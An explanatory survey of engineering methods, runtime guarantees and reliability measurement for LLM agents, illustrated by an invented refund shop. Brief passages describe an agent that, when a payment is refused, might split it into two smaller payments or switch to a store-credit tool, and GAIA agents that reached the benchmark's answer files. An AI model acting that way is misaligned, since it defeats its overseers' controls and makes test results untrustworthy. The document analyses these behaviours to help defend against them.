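# Engineering methods and runtime guarantees for agentic AI systems

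## What agentic systems are, and what a method and a guarantee would be

An agentic system is software in which a language model chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Coding assistants and some customer-service systems work this way. Most of the actions are tool calls, which are requests that an ordinary program carries out, such as running a command, looking up an order or paying a customer. Some systems also let one model hand part of its task to another. Besides giving a bad answer, as a plain chatbot can, an agentic system can mistakenly delete a file or send money to the wrong person.

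In an agentic system, a model chooses the steps while the program runs, whereas a developer writes out the possible steps of a conventional program beforehand. This makes it harder to decide what process a team should follow to build the system and what the team can promise about how it will behave.

An invented example is small enough to reason about in full. A web shop handles refunds with three language-model agents. A service agent talks to customers and accepts their requests, a warehouse agent confirms that returned goods have arrived, and a payment agent pays. A human manager approves refunds above 200 euros. The shop has three requirements:

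- R1: the system pays no refund above 200 euros unless the manager has already approved that order and that amount.
- R2: the system never refunds the same order twice.
- R3: the system eventually pays or refuses every request it has accepted.

An approval of 250 euros for one order does not cover 260 euros for that order, or 250 euros for another order. R2 also prevents an agent from bypassing R1 by paying 260 euros as two refunds of 130.

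### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The shop's service agent would run on the same cycle. Suppose a customer writes that a coat from order 4417 arrived torn and asks for 260 euros back. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the builder's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the customer's message. The model then generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. If the output contains a tool call, such as a look-up of order 4417, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message to the customer with no tool call.

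Developers call the surrounding program a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of it. The model never accesses the payment system directly. It produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness either acts on that text or does not. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the company's agent toolkit, describes the same division, in which the model picks the calls and the developer controls whether they run. Much of what a builder can guarantee depends on this separation between requesting a call and running it.

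The documentation also includes an example in which a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, three of which fail, then reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. The toolkit does not prescribe that sequence. By default it does not limit the sequence's length or cost either, though Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production.

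The prompt grows with every call, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. Bolin notes that a single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted, so a developer cannot simply read what was kept. If the manager's approval of a refund exists only as a sentence in the conversation, it may be lost or altered in the replacement, so the shop should keep approvals in a database.

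### Where behaviour becomes hard to predict

Sampling is the best-known source of variation. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one of them. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero should remove the randomness, because the software then always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why outputs still differ in practice. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order depends on how many users' requests the server processes together, which changes with traffic. In the lab's test, which *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* recounts, 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. Whoever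 runs the server has to fix this, by keeping the order of the additions the same for any number of requests. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so developers who use that model can't even use the setting to reduce variation.

Repeatable output would help a team debug, but it would do little to help it predict how the system will respond to the next customer, whose differently worded complaint produces a different prompt. Sampling is probably a smaller part of the problem than this variation in prompts.

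The builder's instructions are also text in the prompt. In OpenAI's interface, every item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. These roles don't guarantee that the model will follow that order. If a customer writes that the manager has already agreed by telephone, that text has lower priority than the builder's instructions, but only testing can show how reliably the model discounts it.

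Tools and data change as well. Servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, can alter their list of tools mid-conversation, and every tool result brings in text that the builder has never seen. The model may change too. SE-ML's *Engineering LLM-Based Agentic Systems*, part of a series on engineering practice in machine learning, warns that a newer model version or a different sampling parameter can alter the model's reasoning and output structure, and that the inconsistencies spread to downstream components. Anthropic observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models become more capable.

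A model can also change its plan during a run. When a harness refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and, Anthropic reports, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach is often useful in a coding task. In the shop, though, a model whose request for a 260-euro payment was refused might try two payments of 130 euros, or find another tool that issues store credit. The builder therefore has to state the rule in terms of outcomes, because blocking one call may not stop the model from reaching the same result another way.

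With three agents, the text one agent produces becomes part of another's prompt. Zhou (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, finds that such agents often lack explicit contracts stating what each one supplies and needs. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes most of their communication as ad-hoc natural language. If the warehouse agent writes "the coat's here, looks fine", the payment agent has to work out whether that confirms a return.

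### Safety and liveness

A promise about behaviour needs something exact to refer to. Computer scientists use the trace, which is the ordered record of events in one execution, such as request accepted, goods received, approval recorded, payment sent. A property is a set of acceptable traces. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) say a property holds for a program when every execution the program can produce is in that set. They worked with sequences of program states, but events serve equally well. If a builder gives a model a payment tool with no check on it, the possible executions include every payment the tool accepts, such as one of 260 euros without approval. R1 therefore does not hold, however rarely the model would request that payment.

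A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More exactly, if an execution violates a safety property P, some finite prefix of it cannot be continued in any way that satisfies P. R1 and R2 are both safety properties. The payment agent violates R1 as soon as it sends 260 euros without approval, and an approval an hour later does not repair the violation. It violates R2 when it makes the second payment.

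A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If P is a liveness property, every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P, so no finite trace can show a violation. R3 is a liveness property, close to an example that Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service. Even after a customer has waited six weeks, the trace does not violate R3, because the answer could still come. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement the shop sets for a single execution can be split into these two parts.

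The shop needs both. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things points out. R3 rules out the idle system, but a system that refuses every request still meets R1, R2 and R3. None of the three requires that a customer with a valid claim gets the money, so the shop would have to specify or measure that separately.

Few managers would accept "eventually", so suppose the shop promises an answer within 14 days. The deadline turns R3 into a safety property, because once the fourteenth day has ended without an answer, nothing that happens later can make the trace comply. A program that blocks forbidden actions can secure R1, but it cannot secure this deadline, because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that an enforcing program can prevent from actions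 that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the shop's rule, a delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three ticks, the trace still complies. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and no program can prevent it. By contrast, a program can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can watch the clock and block the login.

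The shop can meet the deadline only if something sends an answer. An ordinary program could send a refusal on day 13 whenever the agents have not finished. Automatic refusals are poor service, but the shop would answer in time as long as that program keeps running, without depending on a language model.

### Four claims that sound alike

A runtime guarantee is a statement that a property holds in every execution that meets stated assumptions. People who build or sell agentic systems also make other statements that are easy to mistake for one. About R1 they might offer any of these:

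- If all refunds pass through the payment program, and only the manager can record approvals, no refund above 200 euros ever goes out without approval.
- With 95% confidence, the system breaks R1 in fewer than 0.3% of runs.
- The system broke R1 in none of 1,000 test runs.
- The payment agent's prompt contains the sentence "Never refund more than 200 euros without approval".

Only the statement about every refund is a runtime guarantee. A team could prove it by examining a short program that, before each payment, looks up the approval for that order and amount and stops if it finds none. The proof holds whatever the model requests. The guarantee can still fail if one of the proof's assumptions is false, for example if there is a second route to the bank, someone else has the manager's password, or the manager withdraws an approval between the check and the payment. Anyone who has to accept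 such a system should therefore read the assumptions before the property.

The test result is a rate measured on past runs, and the 0.3% is an upper bound inferred from it. If the system broke R1 with probability p in each run, independently, the chance of seeing no breach in 1,000 runs would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. A shop with 100,000 such runs a year could stay within that bound and still see nearly 300 breaches. The inference also assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones. Fraud, the most important case where money is at stake, breaks that assumption when a fraudster keeps rewording a message until it works.

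The sentence in the prompt is an input, not a claim about behaviour, and its effect has to be measured. Codex has both an instruction and a mechanism for the same rule. The harness describes the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits access to files and the network, in the prompt, and the sandbox enforces those limits. Bolin makes clear that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. Someone who read only the prompt could not tell which rules a mechanism enforces. The shop should probably write the sentence anyway, since a model that follows it will run into the check less often.

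### Engineering methods and the multi-agent field

A guarantee concerns one system, whereas an engineering method is a repeatable process, with defined steps, notations and checks, that a team follows from requirements to a working, maintained system. Winikoff (2025), in *30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, divides a methodology into process, notation, techniques and tools. For R1, a method would fix when someone writes the rule down and in what notation, how the team decides whether a model or an ordinary program applies it, and which checks must pass again after the model changes. Builders of language-model agents have plenty of advice, including a catalogue of 18 architectural patterns that SE-ML describes, but SE-ML says that broader practices have yet to settle.

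Multi-agent engineering, a research field that began in the 1990s, has worked on such methods for much longer. The Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989, as he recalls in *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming*, and set out the idea in full in *Agent-oriented programming* (1993). He defined an agent as an entity whose state a programmer views as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, each with a precise definition. By this definition even a light switch can count as an agent, though describing it that way isn't useful. Shoham presented the approach as a specialisation of object-oriented programming, which allows any kind of state and message. His agents hold these mental components and exchange messages of set types, such as inform, request, promise and decline. One of his examples is similar to R1. A passenger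 asks an airline's clerk program for a second booking that conflicts with the first. The program isn't permitted to double-book, so it asks a supervisor, is refused and tells the passenger. Requests and commitments have defined meanings in Shoham's framework, whereas the shop's agents would exchange ordinary sentences.

A research community grew up around such ideas. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) lists its foundation, journal and conference, along with long-standing platforms such as JADE and Jason. Many of the community's languages program BDI agents, which have explicit beliefs, goals (desires) and adopted plans (intentions). Winikoff takes four properties of an agent from a 2001 paper he wrote with two colleagues, and ties each to something a designer has to specify. An agent is situated in an environment, which requires actions and percepts; reactive, which requires events; proactive,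 which requires goals; and social, which requires messages, protocols and commitments. The shop's agents have all four properties, so the vocabulary fits them. It is less clear that the methods carry over, because researchers developed most of them for agents whose plans a programmer had written. Even for those agents, there is little evidence that the methods help. Winikoff quotes a 2006 paper that reported an average gain of 350% in developer productivity from BDI technology. Its authors worked for Agentis Software, which sold the technology, and he labels the figure an unverified industry claim.

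## Finding out what engineering practice teams follow now

Interviews, a survey and several studies of open-source code show that teams building agentic systems do have working habits, mostly limiting what the agent can do and having a person check its output. But tests miss much of the code around the model, and most of the teams that researchers interviewed had no fixed set of tasks with known right answers for judging a new version. Researchers who say that these teams lack an engineering method usually have one of their own to offer, and the evidence supports only a narrower version of their claim.

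### The case that a method is missing

At the multi-agent field's 2025 workshop on engineering, in Detroit, participants spent an afternoon drawing up a research roadmap. *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues, describes the session. Participants wrote down problems in silence and voted on them. They then turned the leading problems into research questions, proposed solutions, voted again and placed the results on a grid of impact against effort. To keep the discussion concrete, the organisers supplied a case in which robot swarms and a command system help rescuers after an earthquake. Among the problems, modelling the environment got eight votes, explainability seven and communication six. Dynamic environments and people's acceptance of agents got five each, and testing and verification got fewer. Standard communication protocols were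 the most popular solution, with eleven votes.

In the roadmap, Rodriguez and colleagues also note that many of the problems the same workshop listed in 2018 are still open. They infer that more capable models do not by themselves remove engineering deficits and may amplify them. This conclusion seems right for at least some problems. For example, a model that understands every complaint perfectly can still refund an order twice if two copies of the payment agent handle it at once and neither can see the other's payment. The inference from the 2018 list is weaker, because the field's own methods have also not solved those problems in seven years.

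The roadmap is weak evidence about current practice. The session collected opinions on research priorities from people who had chosen to attend, as the paper acknowledges, and who stand to gain if agentic AI turns out to need their work. The vote totals were so small that two or three voters could have changed the order of the list.

Vicent Botti, a multi-agent researcher in Valencia, argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that builders are reinventing earlier work on multi-agent systems. Botti sees the hierarchical planning of older systems in designs where one model plans and hands subtasks to others. Language-model agents that get stuck asking each other questions have a coordination problem that the older field studied with game theory. Dozens of new frameworks don't interoperate easily, much like the fragmented systems that led agent researchers to write standards in the late 1990s.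 Botti fears that newcomers who don't know this literature will repeat its mistakes.

These resemblances are real, but they do not show that the old solutions work for agents that write free text. Botti also concedes that a language model can break down an instruction nobody anticipated, whereas a BDI agent has only the plans in its library, and that the older field's development platforms evolved very slowly.

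The most concrete list of what is missing comes from service-oriented computing, a different field that studies how to build systems from network services with published interfaces. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) names five deficits. First, an ordinary web service publishes a machine-readable description of its operations, but agents describe what they can do in natural language that is neither verified nor binding. Second, developers connect agents in program code rather than in a declarative model that a tool could verify. Third, quality monitoring across a whole workflow is largely absent. Fourth, there are no established practices for versioning agents or detecting drift in their behaviour after a model update. Fifth, security engineering is badly underdeveloped.

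In the refund shop, a capability contract might specify that the warehouse agent takes an order number and answers "received", "not received" or "unknown". The payment agent would then not have to interpret a reply like "the coat's here, looks fine".

Beheshti and colleagues compare the present to distributed computing before it had such contracts, and conclude that their own community should lead. Two research communities have looked at the same systems and each found its own speciality missing, which is a reason for some caution about both. An advantage of the manifesto's list is that readers can check its items against real projects.

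### What teams say they do

The best direct evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and 6 with pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

Teams specify behaviour mainly by writing prompts and fixing the order of work. Of the 53 respondents who said how they construct prompts, 34% wrote them by hand and another 45% drafted them by hand with a model's help. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and the model has freedom only within each task.

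People closely supervise most of the surveyed systems. In 68% of them, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Some teams also restrict what the agent can change. For example, one agent that investigates outages writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the production system. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed workflow, and that agent ran in a sandbox, with automated checks before anything reached production.

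Testing is the weakest part. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. In the survey, 74% said people check the agent's output, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used rules. But only 31 people answered that question, so the 74% is about 23 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through Berkeley events and professional networks. They warn against reading their figures as fixed rates. The interviewed teams also used models that are now several generations old, so the step limits may well have loosened since.

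Still, the interviews and the survey both describe a form of engineering in which teams accept that the model is unreliable and design the system so that its errors do little harm. The shop does the same when it requires a manager's approval above 200 euros. This approach depends on people having time to check, and on errors showing up soon enough to learn from. Feedback on insurance agents, for example, may come only when a patient's approval has been delayed or money has been lost. When the practitioners ranked their priorities, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability and robustness. Participants in the Detroit workshop, by contrast, gave testing few votes.

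### What open-source projects test

Public code is evidence of engineering practice that doesn't depend on teams' own reports. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, classified the unit tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. A unit test checks whether one small piece of a program produces the result the developer expects. More than 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans, and about 1% of tests concerned prompts.

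This distribution is partly sensible, since unit tests work best on code that gives the same answer every time. Teams may also evaluate prompts outside their unit tests, so the 1% probably understates how often they check prompts. Still, the figure suggests that few projects would get an automatic warning if an edit to the service agent's instructions made it stop asking for order numbers.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined documentation, configuration, code and tests in 157 popular agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Of these, 137 had conventional tests, 95 had tests aimed at security or safety, and 78 had evaluations or something similar. Only 8 tested for deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the agent reads.

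They also looked at safeguards, which are common but patchy. In 152 of the projects, an agent could gain similar powers by several routes, such as a built-in command tool and a plug-in. Of those, 142 had some approval or authorisation control and 106 had some sandboxing, but a control on one route may not cover another. The shop would have this problem if it checked approvals in the refund tool but not when the agent issued store credit. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action it protects, whatever the route, and writing a test that fails when someone removes the control. This recommendation would give a team a usable acceptance criterion for a rule like R1.

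Their counts record whether a safeguard or test exists in the repository, not whether it works. The counts also leave out anything a company applies only on its own servers. The team did not measure how far its reviewers agreed while they were developing the categories.

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined how good the existing tests are for ten widely used agents. They singled out the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. In the average project, tests executed 44% of the lines of this code and 41% of its branches (the alternative paths at each decision). They then used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many make a test fail. The tests caught 34% of the planted faults.

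Tests covered 93% of the lines of model-dependent code in Kimi Code, a coding agent, and 5% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research. Xiong and colleagues describe this code as especially neglected, but their figures only partly support that, because average coverage across whole projects was also low, at 49% of lines and 37% of branches. Most of these projects seem to have thin test coverage throughout.

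The thin testing leaves bugs undetected. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that generates tests for this kind of code and found 122 bugs in the ten agents, 88 of them previously unknown. The developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. These were ordinary faults that established testing methods are designed to find. The shop's guarantee for R1 depends on the same kind of code, the few lines that look up an approval before letting a payment through.

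### Harness engineering as an answer

Many practitioners would say they do have a discipline, which they call harness engineering. They keep improving the harness, treating failures as reasons to change it. Zhang and colleagues, in *Loosely-Structured Software*, describe how OpenAI used Codex agents to build and maintain a large codebase this way. The harness included tests, documentation and records of the running software that the agents could inspect.

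Google's *Industrial Agentic Engineering* gives perhaps the firmest version, for agents that write code. Engineers start from verifiable specifications. They accept the agent's code if it passes the tests and the linters (programs that check for style problems and common errors), even if they would have written it differently. When the agent fails, they adjust its tools, searches or prompt until it succeeds consistently, rather than repairing the code by hand.

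This has a good part of what a method needs: a written specification, a rule for acceptance and a procedure for repair. It leaves the quality of the tests to the team, and it suits programming because a machine can check the result within minutes. Pan and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied, unlike coding agents, had no such fast automatic signal. In the shop's case, a test could check whether it paid an order twice, but no linter could tell whether the coat was torn when it arrived.

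General guidance for other kinds of agent is less definite, though Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building Effective Agents* does prescribe an order of work. A team first tries a single model call. If that isn't enough and the subtasks are known, it builds a fixed workflow. It lets the model choose the steps only when nobody can foresee them, and it judges each choice by results, delay and cost. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares this guide with guidance from Microsoft and from LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework. In all three, the team starts from a task and improves the agent until it performs the task well. The guidance is less explicit about how to turn that task into requirements and how to test that the system meets them.

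A shop that followed such guidance would learn what share of refunds its agents handle correctly, but it might never ask whether an approval for 250 euros covers a payment of 260. Researchers have also neglected requirements. In the 355 papers that Ge and colleagues reviewed, requirements had the smallest share of contributions and testing had the largest.

Bayer's Preclinical Information Center, or PRINCE, is a well-documented example of what a careful team does. The system answers scientists' questions about decades of drug-safety studies and drafts regulatory documents. Kulkarni (2026), a consultant at Thoughtworks, which developed PRINCE with Bayer, describes it in *Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems*. The system handles each request in fixed stages: it clarifies what the user wants, plans, searches reports and databases, checks whether the evidence is complete, and writes the response.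 Each stage gets only the information it needs, because early versions that put too much into the prompt were harder to steer and evaluate.

The program saves its state to a database after every stage, which is a basic part of durable execution. If a model call fails, the program retries several times and then switches to another model. The team traces all production traffic and evaluates live answers daily. It also runs the system on stored evaluation datasets whenever it significantly changes the workflow, prompts or models.

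So at least one company has the monitoring that the service-computing manifesto finds largely absent. PRINCE also has an explicit workflow, written in a notation that a program executes, and a rule for when to test again, both of which a method would require. People still have to decide which changes are significant and what score is good enough. The stakes also differ from the shop's, because a scientist can check an answer against the study report before relying on it, whereas the shop has already paid a wrong refund by the time someone finds the error.

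Kulkarni writes that the team did not have harness engineering in mind when it designed PRINCE, but that the label fits in hindsight. The case therefore shows that skilled engineers can arrive at a sound structure, but it is weaker evidence that a second team could do so by following written steps.

### Why the gap persists

Practitioners would probably cite the speed of change first. Prompts and evaluations come to fit one model's behavior, and Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones because an upgrade had broken their workflows. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented home assistant. At first it responds to "It's too dark to read" by turning on the lights. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Both responses are reasonable, so a test that expects one exact answer is of little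 use. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) recounts a webinar where practitioners discussed drift and the need to evaluate models continuously. The speed of change explains why tests and prompts go out of date, but it explains much less about missing requirements, since the shop's three rules would be the same whichever model it used.

A deeper cause may be that prompts determine so much of an agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's effective program at any step is whatever the harness has just given the model, which may include instructions, saved procedures, plans and memories. In some systems, the agents rewrite the files that hold this material. An engineer who reviews the files before release has therefore not seen the program that will run, whereas conventional design methods assume that most of a program's structure is settled before release.

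The available tools don't fill the gap. Agent frameworks make it easy to connect agents without specifying what each one guarantees to the others. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that 96% of the most popular projects use more than one framework. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that general test tools such as PyTest have no built-in way to check the order of an agent's actions, what it delegated, or how often it gives an acceptable answer over repeated runs. But frameworks are only part of the problem, because 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent loop.

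Botti's explanation, that builders and multi-agent researchers have little contact, is harder to test. Builders do borrow from older fields, but often from ones other than multi-agent research. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) takes mutation testing from software engineering, write-ahead logging from databases, and the "confused deputy" from computer security. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The best sign that multi-agent engineering could be useful to builders comes from Hasan and colleagues, who needed a stable vocabulary for the parts of modern agents. They chose JaCaMo, a multi-agent framework that describes a system in terms of agents, their environment and their organisation. Twelve of the 13 kinds of component they found in current projects had a direct counterpart in JaCaMo. The exception was the registry, which lets agents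 find tools and other agents while the system runs. Sharing a vocabulary does not mean sharing a method, however, and none of these studies compared a team that used an older design method, such as Prometheus, with a team that did not.

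## Measuring what an agent does over repeated runs

Before the shop restricts its agents, it can test what they do without restrictions. It needs a copy of the order database, a payment tool that records payments without sending money, and a set of refund requests whose correct outcomes it already knows. Pan and colleagues found that few teams have such a set. Running each request many times would show which rules the agents break, in which cases and how often, and therefore where the shop most needs a mechanism. The test would still only give the rate of violations under test conditions.

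### What an average hides

Suppose the agents handle 90% of the test runs correctly. Every request might succeed 90% of the time. Or half the requests might always succeed while the other half succeed 80% of the time. Or nine in ten might always succeed and the tenth always fail.

When a randomly chosen request is run eight times, the chance that all eight runs succeed depends on how failures are spread across requests. If every request succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9^8, or 43%. If half the requests always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^8, or 58%. If a tenth of the requests always fail and the rest never do, it is 90%.

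Real agents also solve some tasks much more reliably than others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and solved 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

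For a stream of different customers, the mixture doesn't change the number of failures. Eight requests drawn independently all succeed 43% of the time in each of the three cases, because each draw has a 90% chance of success. But the mixture does affect what the shop can do about the failures. If the same tenth of requests always fails, the team can find out what those requests have in common and send them to a person, which isn't possible if every request fails one time in ten.

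### Twelve metrics for fifteen models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough study of this kind, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, where simulated customers want refunds, changes and cancellations, and a run succeeds if it leaves the database in the correct final state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, so the study used only the other 26.

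The researchers ran each task five times, setting the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions in five ways, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made tools and connections fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. At the end of each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model then checked the traces for broken rules.

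They computed twelve metrics from these runs, grouped into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
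| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of one task | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action types | How often each kind of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost, time and calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, against normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy after format changes, against normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
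| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded requests, against normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Squared error of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
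| | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of one task's runs that succeed, and the sum goes over all the tasks. It comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. The refund agents that succeed 90% of the time on every request would score 0.64, the half-and-half mixture 0.68, and the agents that always fail the same tenth a perfect 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the metric is only useful next to the success rate.

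Outcome consistency was modest for every model in the study, and agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which matters for R1 because it is a rule about order. Suppose that in one run the payment agent looks up a 260-euro refund, gets the manager's approval and pays. In another run, it looks up the refund, pays and then gets the approval. Only the second run breaks R1. Both runs contain the same three actions, so their score for action types is 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so their score for order is 1 − 2/3, or one third.

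Most agents still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording requests hurt performance more, and the effect varied more between models. The tracker's top-ranked agent scored 0.84 on the rewording metric, which means it succeeded about a sixth less often when the same requests were reworded. A shop that tests its service agent only with tidy sentences written by its own staff would overestimate how well the agent works.

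Agents have become better at stating how often they succeed, but many still can't tell which tasks they got wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80% of tasks but scored 0.54 on discrimination, where random guessing would score 0.5. The shop should therefore be wary of letting the agent pay when it is confident and ask the manager otherwise.

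The newest models broke far fewer rules than the old ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the tracker's 15 agents have a harm score below 0.5, which corresponds to an average violation worse than "medium". An agent can also break a rule and still complete the task, for example by changing the right booking without verifying who the caller is. The safe success rate counts such a run as a failure, as the shop would want.

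### How much weight the scores bear

The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steeply. Overall reliability is the simple average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare but severe violations. The least accurate agent solved 17% of tasks but still scores 0.69, while the best agent scores 0.87. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and its robustness is measured only against its own poor accuracy. The score therefore has a high floor, which probably explains part of the apparent stagnation. The evidence for stagnation is stronger in single metrics such as discrimination on GAIA, which hasn't noticeably improved and got worse in some of the newest models.

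Five runs per task is also very few. If an agent had an exactly even chance of success on every task, its true outcome consistency would be 0, but its average score from five runs would be 0.2, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. An earlier version of the metric had the opposite fault, giving zero to any task whose runs did not all agree, and Princeton corrected it after readers noticed. The new formula describes only the five observed runs and does not estimate how consistent the agent would be over a thousand.

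A language model judged the violations, which adds errors, and Rabanser and colleagues list human-validated safety measures as future work. The shop can avoid this problem for R1 and R2 because both rules concern recorded payments and approvals, so a short program can check every trace and count the breaches exactly. The shop would need a person or a model only for questions that require judgment, such as whether the service agent was misleading about the returns policy.

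Agents may also find the answers instead of doing the work. While preparing the final version of the study, the Princeton team found that agents working on GAIA had access to a directory containing the correct answers. In many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains that such shortcuts matter even when nobody is harmed, because the test no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does, so the result may not carry over to other settings. The expected outcomes in the shop's test should therefore be stored where none of the agents' tools can reach them.

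### Longer tasks

τ-bench conversations are short, and some agents work for much longer. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, which they sorted by how long a person would need. They ran ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, three times on each task with two different harnesses. This gave 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rate fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more.

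The kind of work mattered as much as the length. On a measure that gives partial credit, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 as tasks got longer, while document processing scores hardly changed. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls. Model rankings changed too, and GLM-4.5 Air went from first on the shortest tasks, at 95%, to fourth on the longest, at 67%. Giving agents a notepad to save observations for later improved no model's results on long tasks and made six models' results worse.

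Khanal and colleagues report that some models do worse on long tasks than their results on short ones predict. If a model succeeds on a short task with probability p, and a long task is like four short ones in a row, it should succeed on the long task with probability p^4. By this estimate, Qwen3 30B should have succeeded on 33% of tasks lasting 30 minutes to two hours, but it succeeded on 22%. The researchers conclude that errors are correlated, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it.

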